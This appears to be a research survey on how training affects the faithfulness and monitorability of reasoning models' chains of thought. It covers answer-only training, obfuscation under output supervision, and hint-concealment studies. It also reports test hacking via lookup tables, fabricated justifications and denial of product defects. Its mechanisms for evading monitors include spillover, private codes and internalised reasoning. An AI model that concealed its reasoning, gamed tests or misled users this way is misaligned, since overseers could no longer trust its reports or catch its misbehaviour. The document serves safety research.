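### Answer-only training of a reasoning model

Many reasoning models put their reasoning in a block between two markers, and an answer-only example can leave that block empty. If the closing marker counts in the loss, the model learns to close the block without reasoning. Suppose 20% of the fine-tuning examples have empty blocks and nothing in their prompts sets them apart. The loss is lowest when the model closes the block at once with probability 0.2, so it would skip reasoning on about a fifth of similar prompts, including hard ones. Masking the empty block from the loss avoids directly training the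 model to skip reasoning.

Leaving the reasoning out of the training data can lower a model's accuracy and shorten its reasoning traces, as happened when Li and colleagues trained a student model on short worked solutions. That student began as an ordinary chat model, so both drops could be larger for a reasoning model.

Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026), in *CoT-Proxy*, got a much better result on long tasks. They trained Qwen3 models on a teacher's actions and left the student's reasoning block empty. A second loss term, a KL divergence measured on text the student had generated, limited drift from the initial model. When the researchers turned reasoning back on, the students reasoned in their own style but acted like the teacher. Kopiczko and colleagues call this "cross-format transfer".

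They also tried putting short summaries of the teacher's reasoning after the empty block, so the student learned to write both a summary and the action. The scores below are success rates on AppWorld, where a model completes everyday tasks in simulated apps.

| Student | Teacher | Training text | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3.6-27B | Actions | 7% | 18% |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3.6-27B | Actions | 12% | 25% |
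| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3.6-27B | Actions and summaries | 7% | 35% |
| Qwen3-4B | GPT-5.6 Luna | Visible outputs and summaries | 7% | 48% |

Training on actions alone raised the smaller student's score by 11 points, and adding the summaries raised it by another 17. With Luna, a closed OpenAI model, as the teacher, that student also went from 3% to 28% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Hiding the raw reasoning therefore doesn't stop outsiders from distilling much of a model's ability, although students trained on the exact traces mostly did better in OpenAI's own comparison.

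These results may not carry over to mathematics problems whose answer is a single number. A long series of actions shows much of the teacher's procedure even without the reasoning, because each action responds to the result of the previous one. The KL term probably matters too, since nothing in the examples maintains the student's habit of reasoning.

Cross-format transfer also creates a problem for anyone reading the student's reasoning. A student that learned new behaviour from examples without reasoning still writes reasoning in its old style before acting. This reasoning may still explain the new behaviour, but training did not require it to do so.

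### Thinking mode fusion

Alibaba's Qwen team wanted a single model that could either reason at length or answer immediately. It trained Qwen3 in four stages: a cold start on long reasoning traces, reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, "thinking mode fusion", and general reinforcement learning. In the fusion stage, the team fine-tuned the reasoning model on a mixture of responses with and without reasoning. A tag in the prompt indicated which kind to write, and the responses without reasoning kept an empty reasoning block to match the format of the others.

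The tag solves the problem of the unmarked 20% by letting the model predict from the prompt whether the block will be empty, so it doesn't have to skip reasoning at random. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the traces in the mixture came from the model after its second stage of training. This should also have limited forgetting.

The fused model could also answer from an unfinished trace when software cut its reasoning short, although the team hadn't trained it to do so. But its scores in thinking mode fell slightly over the last two stages on some of the hardest mathematics and programming tests. The team suspected that the wider range of training tasks caused the drop, and accepted it in return for a more versatile model. The two stages changed several things at once, so we can't tell whether the examples without reasoning were responsible.

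### Steps the model no longer writes

Answer-only training tends to fail on tasks with many dependent steps, as it did when Pengmei and colleagues trained small models to sort four entities. Training on full traces first and then removing the steps can work much better. The first version of this idea used hidden states, the numbers that pass between a model's layers. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* trained an "emulator" to predict, from the question alone, the hidden states of a teacher model that wrote out its steps. The student model then used those predictions in place of written reasoning.

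Deng and colleagues (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, replaced this with a simpler procedure, which removes a few more reasoning tokens at each stage of fine-tuning. Once the first s tokens of an m-token trace are gone, the loss is

L = −log P(z_{s+1}, …, z_m, y | x)

Training starts with s at 0, which is ordinary training on full traces, and s rises until only the answer remains. In the paper's example, the model multiplies 12 by 34, with the digits of every number in reverse order. At stage 0, it writes the partial products 48 and 360 and then the answer, 408. By stage 6, it writes 408 directly. Each stage is a small change, because the model only has to learn to do without a few more tokens, and its weights can already do the rest.

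With this method, the smallest version of GPT-2 learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy without writing any steps. Ordinary answer-only training failed beyond four digits. Mistral 7B, a larger model, also solved over half of the GSM8K problems with this method. Multiplication suits the method because the partial products don't depend on one another, so the network can compute them in parallel. Reasoning in which each step needs the previous result is harder to learn to do without writing the steps, because the network has a fixed number of layers.

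Some later methods keep a series of intermediate steps but represent them as hidden states instead of words. According to *SIM-CoT* (2025), Coconut trains the hidden steps only through the final answer, and CODI distils them from a whole reasoning trajectory. *SIM-CoT* supervises each hidden step separately and reports that this makes training more stable. The main motive for these methods is efficiency, since written reasoning is slow to generate and often repetitive. However, a monitor can no longer read the intermediate steps in any of them.

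A developer could follow a similar schedule without meaning to, by training a model over several rounds on ever shorter traces while still training it to give the same answers. The model may drop steps it never needed or do necessary ones internally, and benchmark accuracy would look the same in both cases.

### Perplexity and unwritten reasoning

The ability to work without writing also grows when nobody removes any steps. In November 2026, Wang, Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, an OpenAI study, reported that lower base-model perplexity goes with better performance without written reasoning, and that some changes to the architecture also improve it. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it didn't train on:

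perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(x_t | earlier tokens))

N is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports a log perplexity on the company's main test set of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for its latest models. If these are natural logarithms, the perplexities are about 2.7, about 2.5 and below about 2.2.

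One plausible explanation is that ordinary text often gives answers without showing how they were reached. An invoice, for example, lists prices and then a total, so a model that predicts the total well has to do the addition before it writes the first digit. In this respect, pretraining resembles answer-only training at a very large scale, and a model that gets better at it learns to do more within a single forward pass.

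draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collects further evidence of the correlation and concludes that better perplexity makes models harder to monitor. It calls on all the leading developers to publish how their models' perplexity relates to the length of task those models can do without written reasoning. A correlation of this kind can't separate the effect of perplexity from everything else that changes between model generations, such as size and training data. Wang and colleagues also describe performance without written reasoning as an imperfect proxy for monitorability, since a model that can do without the text may still write it. Even so, they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

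Improvements in perplexity seem to have first made written reasoning useful to language models and then made some of it unnecessary. OpenAI credits GPT-4, at 0.91 on this measure, with being able to use written reasoning productively, which led to today's reasoning models. Because further improvement now lets models skip some of that writing, fine-tuning on answers alone has become riskier. A model that needs written steps loses accuracy when it stops writing them, which the developer will notice, but a model that no longer needs them can stop without any drop in its scores.

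### How training on answers changes the reasoning

Safety researchers have a different reason for wanting to exclude reasoning from training. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) recommends against applying strong optimization pressure directly to the reasoning, because a model may respond by hiding its intent. It suggests having a separate model summarize or clean the reasoning for users who shouldn't see the raw text. The obvious way to avoid direct pressure on the reasoning is to base the reward only on the answer.

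*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori et al., 2025) showed that training a model against a monitor that reads only its outputs can still obfuscate its reasoning. The bad behaviour continues, but a monitor reading the reasoning can no longer detect it. This effect, called spillover, has two causes.

The first is the way reinforcement learning assigns credit. Let T(y) be the reward for doing the task and C(y) the penalty when the monitor objects to the output. The policy gradient is

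∇J = E[(T(y) − C(y)) × (∇log π(z | x) + ∇log π(y | x, z))]

The penalty therefore multiplies the first gradient, which trains the reasoning, as well as the second.

Suppose a model exploits a flaw in a test on every attempt and mentions the flaw in half of its reasoning traces. Its answer mentions the flaw 60% of the time when the reasoning does, and 20% of the time when the reasoning doesn't. If the model loses one point each time an answer mentions the flaw, reasoning traces that mention it lose 0.6 points on average and the others lose 0.2. Training therefore makes the model mention the flaw less often in its reasoning. The model keeps exploiting the flaw, because the penalty applies only to mentioning it.

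The second cause is that the same weights write the reasoning and the answer. Even if the penalty affected only the answer's gradient, a model that learned to avoid a topic in its answers might also start to avoid it in its reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning on answers alone avoids the first cause, because the model samples no reasoning that could receive credit, but the second still applies. Effects of this kind can transfer between formats. Kopiczko and colleagues trained student models with empty reasoning blocks, and this changed how the models behaved after full reasoning.

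Drori and colleagues propose a remedy for each cause. One keeps the penalty, C, in the gradient for the output tokens but removes it from the gradient for the reasoning tokens, so that only the task reward trains the reasoning. The other uses two models, a "mind" that writes the reasoning and a "face" that reads it and writes the output, so that training the face doesn't change the mind's weights. They report that the remedies gave a better combination of monitorability and task performance than regular training.

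Using two models takes more memory and makes training more complicated. The mind may also still learn indirectly to leave out openly stated plans, because such plans will earn less task reward if the face learns to respond to them by doing the task less well. A developer would have to measure how large this effect is.

If a model's reasoning mentions misbehaviour less often after a penalty is introduced, the penalty may have stopped the model from exploiting a flaw, or only from writing about it. To tell which, a developer has to measure the behaviour separately from the text. One way is to plant a hint that the model can use to cheat, then compare how often the model uses the hint with how often its reasoning mentions it, before and after training on answers.

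Such tests are worth running even when the developer meant to exclude the reasoning completely. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in about 8% of training episodes, and that this was at least the second such incident.

Leaving the reasoning out therefore helps mainly against one danger, which is rewarding a model directly for reasoning that looks good. It protects much less against spillover unless the developer also separates the rewards or the weights, and it does not protect against a base model's growing ability to solve problems without writing out its reasoning. It can also weaken the habit of reasoning, so a model that trains largely on answers needs some other part of its training to maintain that habit, as the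 KL term on the student's own text probably did in *CoT-Proxy*.

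## Whether trained reasoning gives a true account of the answer

A model that keeps writing out its steps is easier to oversee only if those steps at least partly reflect how it reached its answer. Researchers test this faithfulness indirectly, by changing the question or the reasoning and seeing how the answer changes, because the model's internal computation is very hard to read and so hard to compare directly with the text.

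### Planting a hint

In 2025, Anthropic put hints into multiple-choice questions for two reasoning models, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. The hints included a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option, invented metadata containing an answer, and a message telling the model that it had gained unauthorized access to the system and could decide whether to use the answer it found. A faithful trace should mention any hint that affected the model's choice. Claude's traces did so 25% of the time and R1's 39%. Traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

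*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested the same six kinds of hint on 12 openly available reasoning models. The share of affected answers whose reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted this share better than model size did. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a user who saw only the answers would have missed most of the acknowledgements.

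The rates also depend on the classifier and the hint, so a single percentage for a model means little without the details of the test. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates as much as 12.9 percentage points apart. He also cites a study of logic puzzles in which R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

Planted hints can reveal only the influences that a researcher has thought to plant. They also provide little evidence about reasoning that the model needs to reach its answer, because it can copy a hinted option without working anything out. Dhoot, a research fellow who posts on LessWrong, tested eleven models and found that they readily followed simple hints, but wrote out the calculation when a hint required one. Anthropic similarly says that the questions in its own study were not hard enough to require written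 reasoning.

### Cutting and altering steps

Another way to test faithfulness is to interfere with the reasoning. In a 2023 study of Claude models, which Young describes, Lanham and colleagues cut traces short, inserted mistakes and paraphrased steps. How much the answer depended on the trace varied substantially from task to task.

In the cafeteria problem, a researcher could change "23 − 20 = 3" to "23 − 20 = 5" and let the model continue. If it answers 11, it relied on the altered step. If it answers 9, it may have ignored the step, or it may have used the step but corrected the error without writing the correction down. Cutting a trace short has a similar weakness. A model that reaches the right answer from half a trace may have computed the rest internally, but it may still have used the written steps when it produced the full trace.

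A model's written reasoning can determine its answer and still leave out an important influence. For example, a hint might lead the model to favour option C, after which it writes a false argument for C and bases its answer on that argument. Altering the argument would change the answer, so the trace looks faithful even though it doesn't mention the hint that prompted the argument.

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, separate three properties that a faithful trace needs. With P for the prompt, C for the reasoning and A for the answer, they are:

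- sufficiency: H(A | C) is low, so the reasoning contains enough to determine the answer
- completeness: I(P; A | C) ≈ 0, so the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer once the reasoning is known
- necessity: changing C changes A

H is entropy, as before, and I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Planting a hint tests completeness, and cutting or altering steps tests necessity. A trace can have any of these properties without the others.

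Tests of different properties can give opposite results about which of two models is more faithful. On questions where a hint changed the answer, judges found that Qwen3-8B's reasoning acknowledged the hint 89.4% of the time, compared with 54.3% for DeepSeek's distilled 14-billion-parameter model. Jia and colleagues then measured how far each model's answer distribution shifted when they blocked its access to the reasoning. By this measure of how necessary the reasoning is to the answer, Qwen3-8B was less faithful. A gradient-based measure, which compares how sensitive the answer is to prompt tokens and to reasoning tokens, gave the same ranking as the judges' findings, so Jia and colleagues rely mainly on it.

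### What the loss on a trace requires

Ordinary training does not require a model's answer to depend on its reasoning. The fine-tuning loss on the reasoning falls as the model's text becomes more like the reasoning in the training data. The loss on the answer falls as the model gets better at predicting it, whether from the reasoning or directly from the question. In the cafeteria problem, a model that reads 9 off its last written step and one that works out 23 − 20 + 6 internally would have the same loss on the answer if both gave it a probability of 0.99.

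The loss differs between these models only on examples where the reasoning and the question point to different answers. Such examples enter the data when a developer keeps every trace with a correct answer, including those whose steps lead to a different answer, which partly trained models can produce. Training on them makes the problem worse, because the model can predict the correct answer only by ignoring the reasoning.

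Reinforcement learning that checks only the answer doesn't directly reward a true account of how the model reached it either. On problems the model can't solve without reasoning, it rewards text that helps the model get the answer right. But it doesn't reward mentioning a hint, and on easy questions the model can get the answer right with almost any reasoning text.

Anthropic tested whether training on harder problems would make a model's reasoning more faithful, using reinforcement learning to train an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on challenging mathematics and programming. Faithfulness on the hint test at first rose by 63% in relative terms on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and by 41% on GPQA. It then levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA.

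In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing the wrong answers that hints pointed to. The models learned to do this on more than 99% of the prompts, but in most of the test scenarios they mentioned using the hints less than 2% of the time. Instead, they often wrote an argument for why the wrong answer was right. The reward depended only on the option chosen, so inventing an argument did not reduce it.

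### One model through four stages

Dhoot studied the effect of each training stage in OLMo-3, an openly released model whose developer, Ai2, also published intermediate versions. He tested the pretrained model and the versions after supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization and reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimization uses pairs of responses and makes the better one in each pair more likely relative to the worse one.

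Dhoot selected 100 questions that the models could answer and planted a wrong answer in the metadata of each. Each version wrote 20 responses per question. He recorded how often the model gave the planted answer, and how often the reasoning in those cases concealed the planted answer's influence.

The pretrained model followed the hint in about one response in ten and had the highest concealment rate, but that rate was mostly an artefact. In 85% of the responses counted as concealment, the model wrote tens of thousands of characters, often repeating the question, without discussing the metadata. Others contained no reasoning or gave it after the answer.

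Supervised fine-tuning nearly doubled the rate of following the hint and cut concealment to 43%, the lowest of the four stages. In about half of the cases Dhoot describes, the fine-tuned model worked out the correct answer, pointed out that the metadata disagreed, and gave the planted answer anyway. After preference training, concealment rose above 50%. The model stopped pointing out the disagreement and often changed a constant or dropped a minus sign so that the calculation gave the planted answer. Perhaps the preferred responses in the training pairs sounded more confident, though Dhoot didn't test this. Reinforcement learning reduced hint-following to its lowest level but left concealment about the same.

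Fine-tuning on reasoning text therefore does not necessarily make traces less open, and the later stage that increased concealment did not check correctness. The concealment rate can exaggerate the change, however, because it counts only responses that follow the hint. Suppose the model followed the hint in 19% of responses after fine-tuning and 17% after preference training, and concealed it in 43% and 52% of those. The share of all responses that followed the hint and concealed it would rise only from 8% to 9%. The study covers only one family of models and one simple kind of hint, although a smaller test on GPQA questions showed a similar pattern.

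### How the training data changes the result

Reinforcement learning sometimes makes reasoning easier to monitor even when monitorability isn't rewarded. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* examined when this happens, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and DeepSeek's smallest distilled model. Both had already been trained on long reasoning traces. Separate copies were then trained with GRPO on mathematics, programming, science, instruction following, or mixtures of these, with rewards only for correct answers and format. A monitor then read the reasoning, mostly to detect the influence of planted hints.

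The table shows average gains in the monitor's g-mean² score on science, programming and general questions. The first column gives the largest gain in the first 300 steps, and the second gives any further gain over that peak.

| Training data | Steps 0–300 | Steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| All four kinds | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| All except instruction following | +0.12 | +0.05 |
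| Programming | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |

Most of the improvement came early, and the mathematics and science runs then stopped improving. The first column shows the best checkpoint from each run, so random variation alone would raise its numbers. The differences between rows are therefore more informative than the size of the gains. Training on science even made the Qwen3 model slightly harder to monitor on science questions, and much harder to monitor on programming questions and on a test for deliberate underperformance.

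Instruction-following data also helped when it came last. Models that trained on the other three kinds of data and then on instruction following reached peak scores of 0.639 and 0.566, compared with 0.542 and 0.420 without the extra stage. They trained for 1,200 steps instead of 800, which may explain some of the gain, but extra training did little for most of the other runs.

Monitorability didn't reliably improve with task performance. Higher monitorability was associated with lower response entropy, more attention to the prompt and, often, less attention from the answer to the reasoning. This may explain why instruction following helped. A model that learns to check every requirement in a prompt is likely to discuss a hint planted there, even if its answer doesn't rely more on the written reasoning.

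### When accuracy rises and agreement falls

Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, found that as reinforcement learning continued, vision-language models, which answer questions about images, became more accurate on visual questions, but their reasoning agreed with their answers less often. They mainly use "faithfulness" to mean this agreement. A reasoning trace fails their test if it concludes that a person in the picture is facing left and the model then answers "right", but it would pass if it invented a reason for the answer the model gives.

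They also tested five existing models, each a version of the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model after reinforcement learning. In one test they began the model's reasoning with a false statement about the image. Some models still answered correctly even though their reasoning went on to support the wrong option. The models that best withstood such interference were also those whose reasoning and answers disagreed most often. A false statement in the reasoning has little effect on a model's answer if the model can ignore its reasoning.

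The models hardly needed to reason in words on many of these questions. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an empty remark, accuracy usually changed by less than two points, and one model, ViGoRL-Spatial, did better on all five main benchmarks. If a model can answer from the image alone, reinforcement learning can improve its answers without improving the reasoning text before them.

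### Why the results differ

The studies appear to disagree about the effect of reinforcement learning. It left concealment about the same in OLMo-3, made reasoning easier to monitor in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, and reduced agreement in the vision-language models. Part of the disagreement comes from differences between the tests. Dhoot measured omissions among responses that followed a hint, g-mean² also accounts for false alarms, and Zhao and colleagues compared two parts of the same response. A model that openly discusses a hint and then gives an answer its reasoning doesn't support would do well on the first test and badly on the last.

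The starting point matters too. OLMo-3 had gone through preference training before its reinforcement learning, and Dhoot examined only the finished model, so he couldn't have detected an early rise that later faded. The data also differed, and the table above shows how much that can matter even with the same models and algorithm.

Anthropic found that reasoning was less faithful on harder questions. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* found that harder test problems were less monitorable, and that training on very hard problems brought almost no gain, while training on medium-difficulty ones did better. These results are surprising if hard problems force a model to write out its reasoning, since that should make the reasoning more faithful. One likely reason is that a planted hint removes the need to solve the problem. The harder the question, the more work the hint saves, and the more of the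 written argument is unnecessary. The results therefore don't contradict the view that models must write down long calculations they can't do internally. In training, a problem that the model almost never solves provides little signal of any kind.

### Changing how the model learns from a trace

Since ordinary training doesn't make the answer depend on the reasoning, researchers have tried to add that requirement. Liu and colleagues did so within rejection sampling. They keep traces with correct answers, as usual, and have a strong language model work out which earlier steps each step logically needs. Training then maximizes

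(1 − α) log p_F(trace | question) + α log p_H(trace | question)

In p_F, each step can depend on everything before it, while in p_H it can depend only on the question and the steps it logically needs. In the cafeteria trace, "Plus 6 is 9" needs the result "3 left" but not the later aside about the order of purchases. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly training favours traces whose steps the model can predict from only the question and the steps they logically need.

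The unfaithfulness score is the percentage of the model's dependence on earlier text that falls outside those grounds. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on MATH, one round of ordinary rejection sampling raised the score from 17.3 to 19.8, a direct sign that training a model on its own correct traces can make its reasoning less faithful. The new objective gave 19.7, no detectable improvement over rejection sampling given standard errors of about 0.6. When steps that didn't lead to the answer were also deleted, the score fell to 18.3, still above the original 17.3.

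On a harder set of problems, ordinary rejection sampling left the score unchanged at 22.1, and the combined method lowered it to 20.9. Accuracy didn't fall on either set. Liu and colleagues call the gains in faithfulness relatively modest.

Jia and colleagues instead changed the updates in reinforcement learning, leaving the samples and rewards as they were. They tried four changes:

- The update mask stops answer tokens from attending to the prompt while the software computes the update, so the prompt can influence the answer only through the reasoning.
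- The gradient mask leaves the model's computation unchanged but blocks the learning signal along the same direct path.
- CoT Gradient allows only the computations at reasoning tokens to change the weights directly.
- FACT disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt during the update, which makes relying on it directly less rewarding.

The first test of the four changes used arithmetic problems with a hint that was right 75% of the time. A 1-billion-parameter Gemma model with ordinary training learned to follow the hint and rarely mentioned it. All four changes made the hint appear more often in the reasoning, and CoT Gradient also gave the highest accuracy when the hint was wrong.

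In a second task, larger Gemma models had to repair faulty programs, and the reward depended on tests the models could see. They learned to write a lookup table of the expected outputs. These programs passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. After ordinary training, the lookup table almost never appeared in the reasoning. CoT Gradient, the update mask and FACT made it appear much more often, but the gradient mask didn't.

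The model kept cheating, but the benefit was that a monitor could see it. The reasoning sometimes did little to explain the cheating. In one published example, it mentions some missing edge cases, introduces a corrected version, and then gives the lookup table without explaining its purpose. A monitor that can read code would catch this, but the reasoning contains no stated plan to cheat.

CoT Gradient also had an effect in a setting it wasn't trained on. Jia and colleagues used it to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with no hints, then planted wrong hints in the test. The model followed them about as often as a model with ordinary training did. But the share of its hint-following traces that contained the hinted value reached about 90%, while that share declined during ordinary training. The two models were equally accurate without hints. The two masks are less practical,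 because they don't work with the efficient attention software that large models use, and Jia and colleagues couldn't run them in this experiment.

### Rewarding informative reasoning

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) reward reasoning that lets a reader predict what the model would do in a slightly different situation. They pair each question with a second version, for example one without the planted cue. Another language model, the simulator, reads the model's reasoning and answer on the first version and predicts the model's answer on the second. The reasoning counts as faithful if the prediction is right.

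If it is wrong, the model rewrites its own reasoning to state the cue's influence, with up to ten attempts to make the simulator's prediction come true. The model then trains on pairs of good and bad traces. For a positive example with reasoning r⁺ and answer y⁺, and a negative one with r⁻ and y⁻, the loss is

−R log p(r⁺, y⁺ | x) − 0.4 R log(1 − p(r⁻, y⁻ | x))

apart from a small constant for numerical stability. R gives the example more or less weight according to whether the reasoning helped or misled the simulator. The objective doesn't penalize the model for following a cue, only for reasoning that gives a misleading picture of whether it did.

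Hase and Potts show how this changed one response. A user asked whether it was wrong for someone to eat the doughnut her husband was saving, and added that she thought it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model, noted her opinion in its reasoning, then called the act minor and answered "no", without stating that her view had influenced it. After training, it reasoned that the act was inconsiderate and that it would normally answer "yes", then stated that it was changing its answer to match her view.

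For this model, the method raised the monitor's score by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. On one of them, a set of logic questions called SNLI, the monitor detected 87% of the cases where a cue had changed the answer, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. Someone who could see only the answers got no better at spotting the cue's influence, so the gain came from the reasoning.

Rewriting was also about five times faster than reinforcement learning with the same reward. It scored 81% on unfamiliar cues, compared with about 67% for reinforcement learning. Rewriting kept traces at about their original length, while reinforcement learning made them a third longer.

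More varied changes to the question were much harder. Hase and Potts had a language model write related questions, such as ones asking for the least likely outcome instead of the most likely. The simulator's accuracy improved by only about two points. On two of the four datasets, that improvement came from more predictable answers rather than better reasoning.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, dispense with the simulator. For each prompt x, the model writes n traces with reasoning z and output o. Each trace earns a reward of

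r_i = (1/|o_i|) [log p(o_i | x, z_i) − log((1/n) Σ_k p(o_i | x, z_k))]

where |o_i| is the length of the output. The reward is high if an output is much likelier after its own reasoning than after the other reasoning the model wrote for the same prompt. Suppose there are four traces, and an output has probability 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after each of the others. The average is 0.35, so the reward before dividing by length is log(0.8/0.35), or 0.83. If the output were equally likely after all four, the reward would be zero, because knowing which reasoning came first wouldn't help anyone predict the output.

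The average of this quantity over traces estimates the mutual information between reasoning and output, given the prompt. Anwar and colleagues cap the reward for the most informative quarter of the traces, which directs training towards the others. They also limit how far the probability of an output, given the reasoning, can move from its value under the original model.

They first tried the method on models whose reasoning had become less informative. The results below are from a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks while hiding this from a monitor. A "hack" is a program that passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones.

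| Model | Hacks | Correct programs | Hacks the monitor caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Information reward only | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Information reward with the limit | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

The limit on change lowered the detection rate somewhat, but it kept false alarms rare and led to far more correct programs. The monitor still missed most of the remaining hacks. In a second case, gpt-oss-120b had learned to deny product defects to customers. Its denials fell from 55.6% to 24.5%, and the monitor's detection rate rose from 39.5% to 93.1%.

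Training gpt-oss-120b to write shorter reasoning had lowered a judge's rating of its reasoning from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The method also recovered 56% of this loss, which was small, and kept 80% of the reduction in length.

Much of the improvement in the first two cases came from better behaviour. Anwar and colleagues distinguish "revelation", in which the model keeps its strategy and describes it more openly, from "replacement", in which it switches to a different strategy and matching reasoning. Their objective doesn't favour either. Replacement can be welcome, as when the model starts to write correct programs, but it doesn't show that the model has become more open about its earlier strategies.

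### Better scores without better faithfulness

All these methods optimize a proxy for faithfulness, and a model can improve on the proxy without becoming more faithful. Zhao and colleagues added a reward for agreement between reasoning and answer, and agreement recovered. But when they combined the reward with training on misleading captions, the models were prone to fall back on shortcuts and did not resist misleading text any more reliably.

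Hase and Potts penalize false reports of a cue's influence, so a model can't do well by claiming that every cue influenced it. Their method also brought gains on unfamiliar cues, which makes it unlikely that the model just memorized particular phrases. But the method barely helped with cues that argue against an option. With a Qwen3 model, the monitor's score on these cues rose only from 53% to 57%, while its score on cues that favour an option rose from 34% to 72%. Training on planted cues also didn't help with the more varied questions, or vice versa. The model seems to have learned to report certain familiar kinds of influence, and Hase and Potts suggest that covering more kinds may require much more varied training data.

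In the doughnut example, the new reasoning correctly predicts that the model would have answered differently without the user's opinion. But this doesn't establish the sequence described in the reasoning, in which the model first reached that different judgment and then gave way to the user.

Jia and colleagues leave faithfulness scores out of the reward, so their models are not trained to score well with a judge. They check the results with several independent measures, including how much the answer changes when they alter the hint in the prompt or in the reasoning. In the arithmetic task, three of the four changes to training kept the answer at least about as sensitive to the hint in the reasoning as to the one in the prompt, while ordinary training made it increasingly sensitive to the prompt. This is better evidence of faithfulness than a rise in mentions of the hint would be on its own.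 They still describe their measures as diagnostics, not definitive tests of the model's internal process.

Anwar and colleagues address most directly the worry that training could make a model better at manipulating its reasoning. They say it shouldn't, but concede that no training objective can guarantee this. Part of their answer is that they train without a monitor, so the model gets no feedback on how to evade one. Training against a monitor creates direct pressure to evade it.

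The model could still raise the reward by inventing a private code, such as starting its reasoning with "First" before one answer and "Okay" before another. The limit on change is meant to discourage this. If "Okay" was unrelated to the answer in the original model, the trained model can't use it to signal one without moving away from the original. But the limit doesn't cover which reasoning the model writes, so a code that already existed in the original model could spread without penalty. On GPQA questions, Anwar and colleagues found no meaningful increase in the model's ability to control its reasoning on request, after allowing for length.

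They also tested whether training made the answer depend more on the reasoning. They sampled continuations after each part of a trace and looked for parts that shifted the probability of the final answer by at least 0.10. After training, the share of GPQA traces with at least one such part rose from 41.9% to 45.5% at most, and from 37.4% to 41.9% for the model with shortened reasoning. These differences are well within the margins of error. The uncompressed model's traces also grew by about 60%, which gave them more chances to contain such a part. The objective therefore made outputs easier to predict from the reasoning, but there is only weak evidence that it made the answer depend more on the reasoning.

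## What else passes from the reasoning to the student

Anwar and colleagues checked whether their training had made the model better at controlling its reasoning on request, since a model that can do this might be able to keep a plan out of its written reasoning. The same check is needed after ordinary fine-tuning on another model's traces, because the student learns to reproduce every token of a trace. It can pick up the teacher's habits about what to disclose, and even its preferences, along with its methods.

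### Measuring controllability

The usual test of controllability is CoT-Control, which OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* introduced in March 2026. It has over 13,000 tasks, each pairing a benchmark problem with one instruction about the reasoning, such as writing only in lowercase or adding a given word to every sentence. The score is the share of reasoning traces that follow the instruction. OpenAI tested 13 models and reports that no current frontier model scored above 15.4%. That figure presumably excludes older models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 36.1%.

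The models understood the instructions. According to The Decoder, they scored between 37.8% and 69.3% when the instructions applied to the final output rather than to the reasoning. GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR", used it several times, remarked on the slip in its reasoning, and then used it four more times.

Long traces make compliance harder because each sentence is another chance to slip. A model that follows an instruction in 99% of its sentences would complete a 50-sentence trace without a slip about 61% of the time, but a 500-sentence trace less than 1% of the time. Scores are therefore comparable only at similar lengths. GPT-5.4 Thinking's 0.3% was for reasoning of 10,000 characters, perhaps two or three times as long as the traces in the later comparison of GPT-5.5 Thinking, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Length can't explain Astra's much higher score in that comparison, because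 Financial Express reports all three scores for traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens.

### Why controllability fell and then rose

In March, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning on mathematics lowered the controllability score of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model by more than a factor of ten. OpenAI said at the time that it didn't understand why current models scored so low or know whether they would continue to. In November, Wang, Pachocki and colleagues reported that both reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase controllability.

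These findings are compatible. Reinforcement learning on mathematics does not reward a model for following instructions about its reasoning, and it tends to lengthen traces, which by itself lowers the score. Developers train their flagship models on a much wider range of tasks, many of which reward following detailed instructions, and a model could apply that skill to its reasoning. This is only a guess about the change between GPT-5.5 and Astra, since the architecture and much else also changed.

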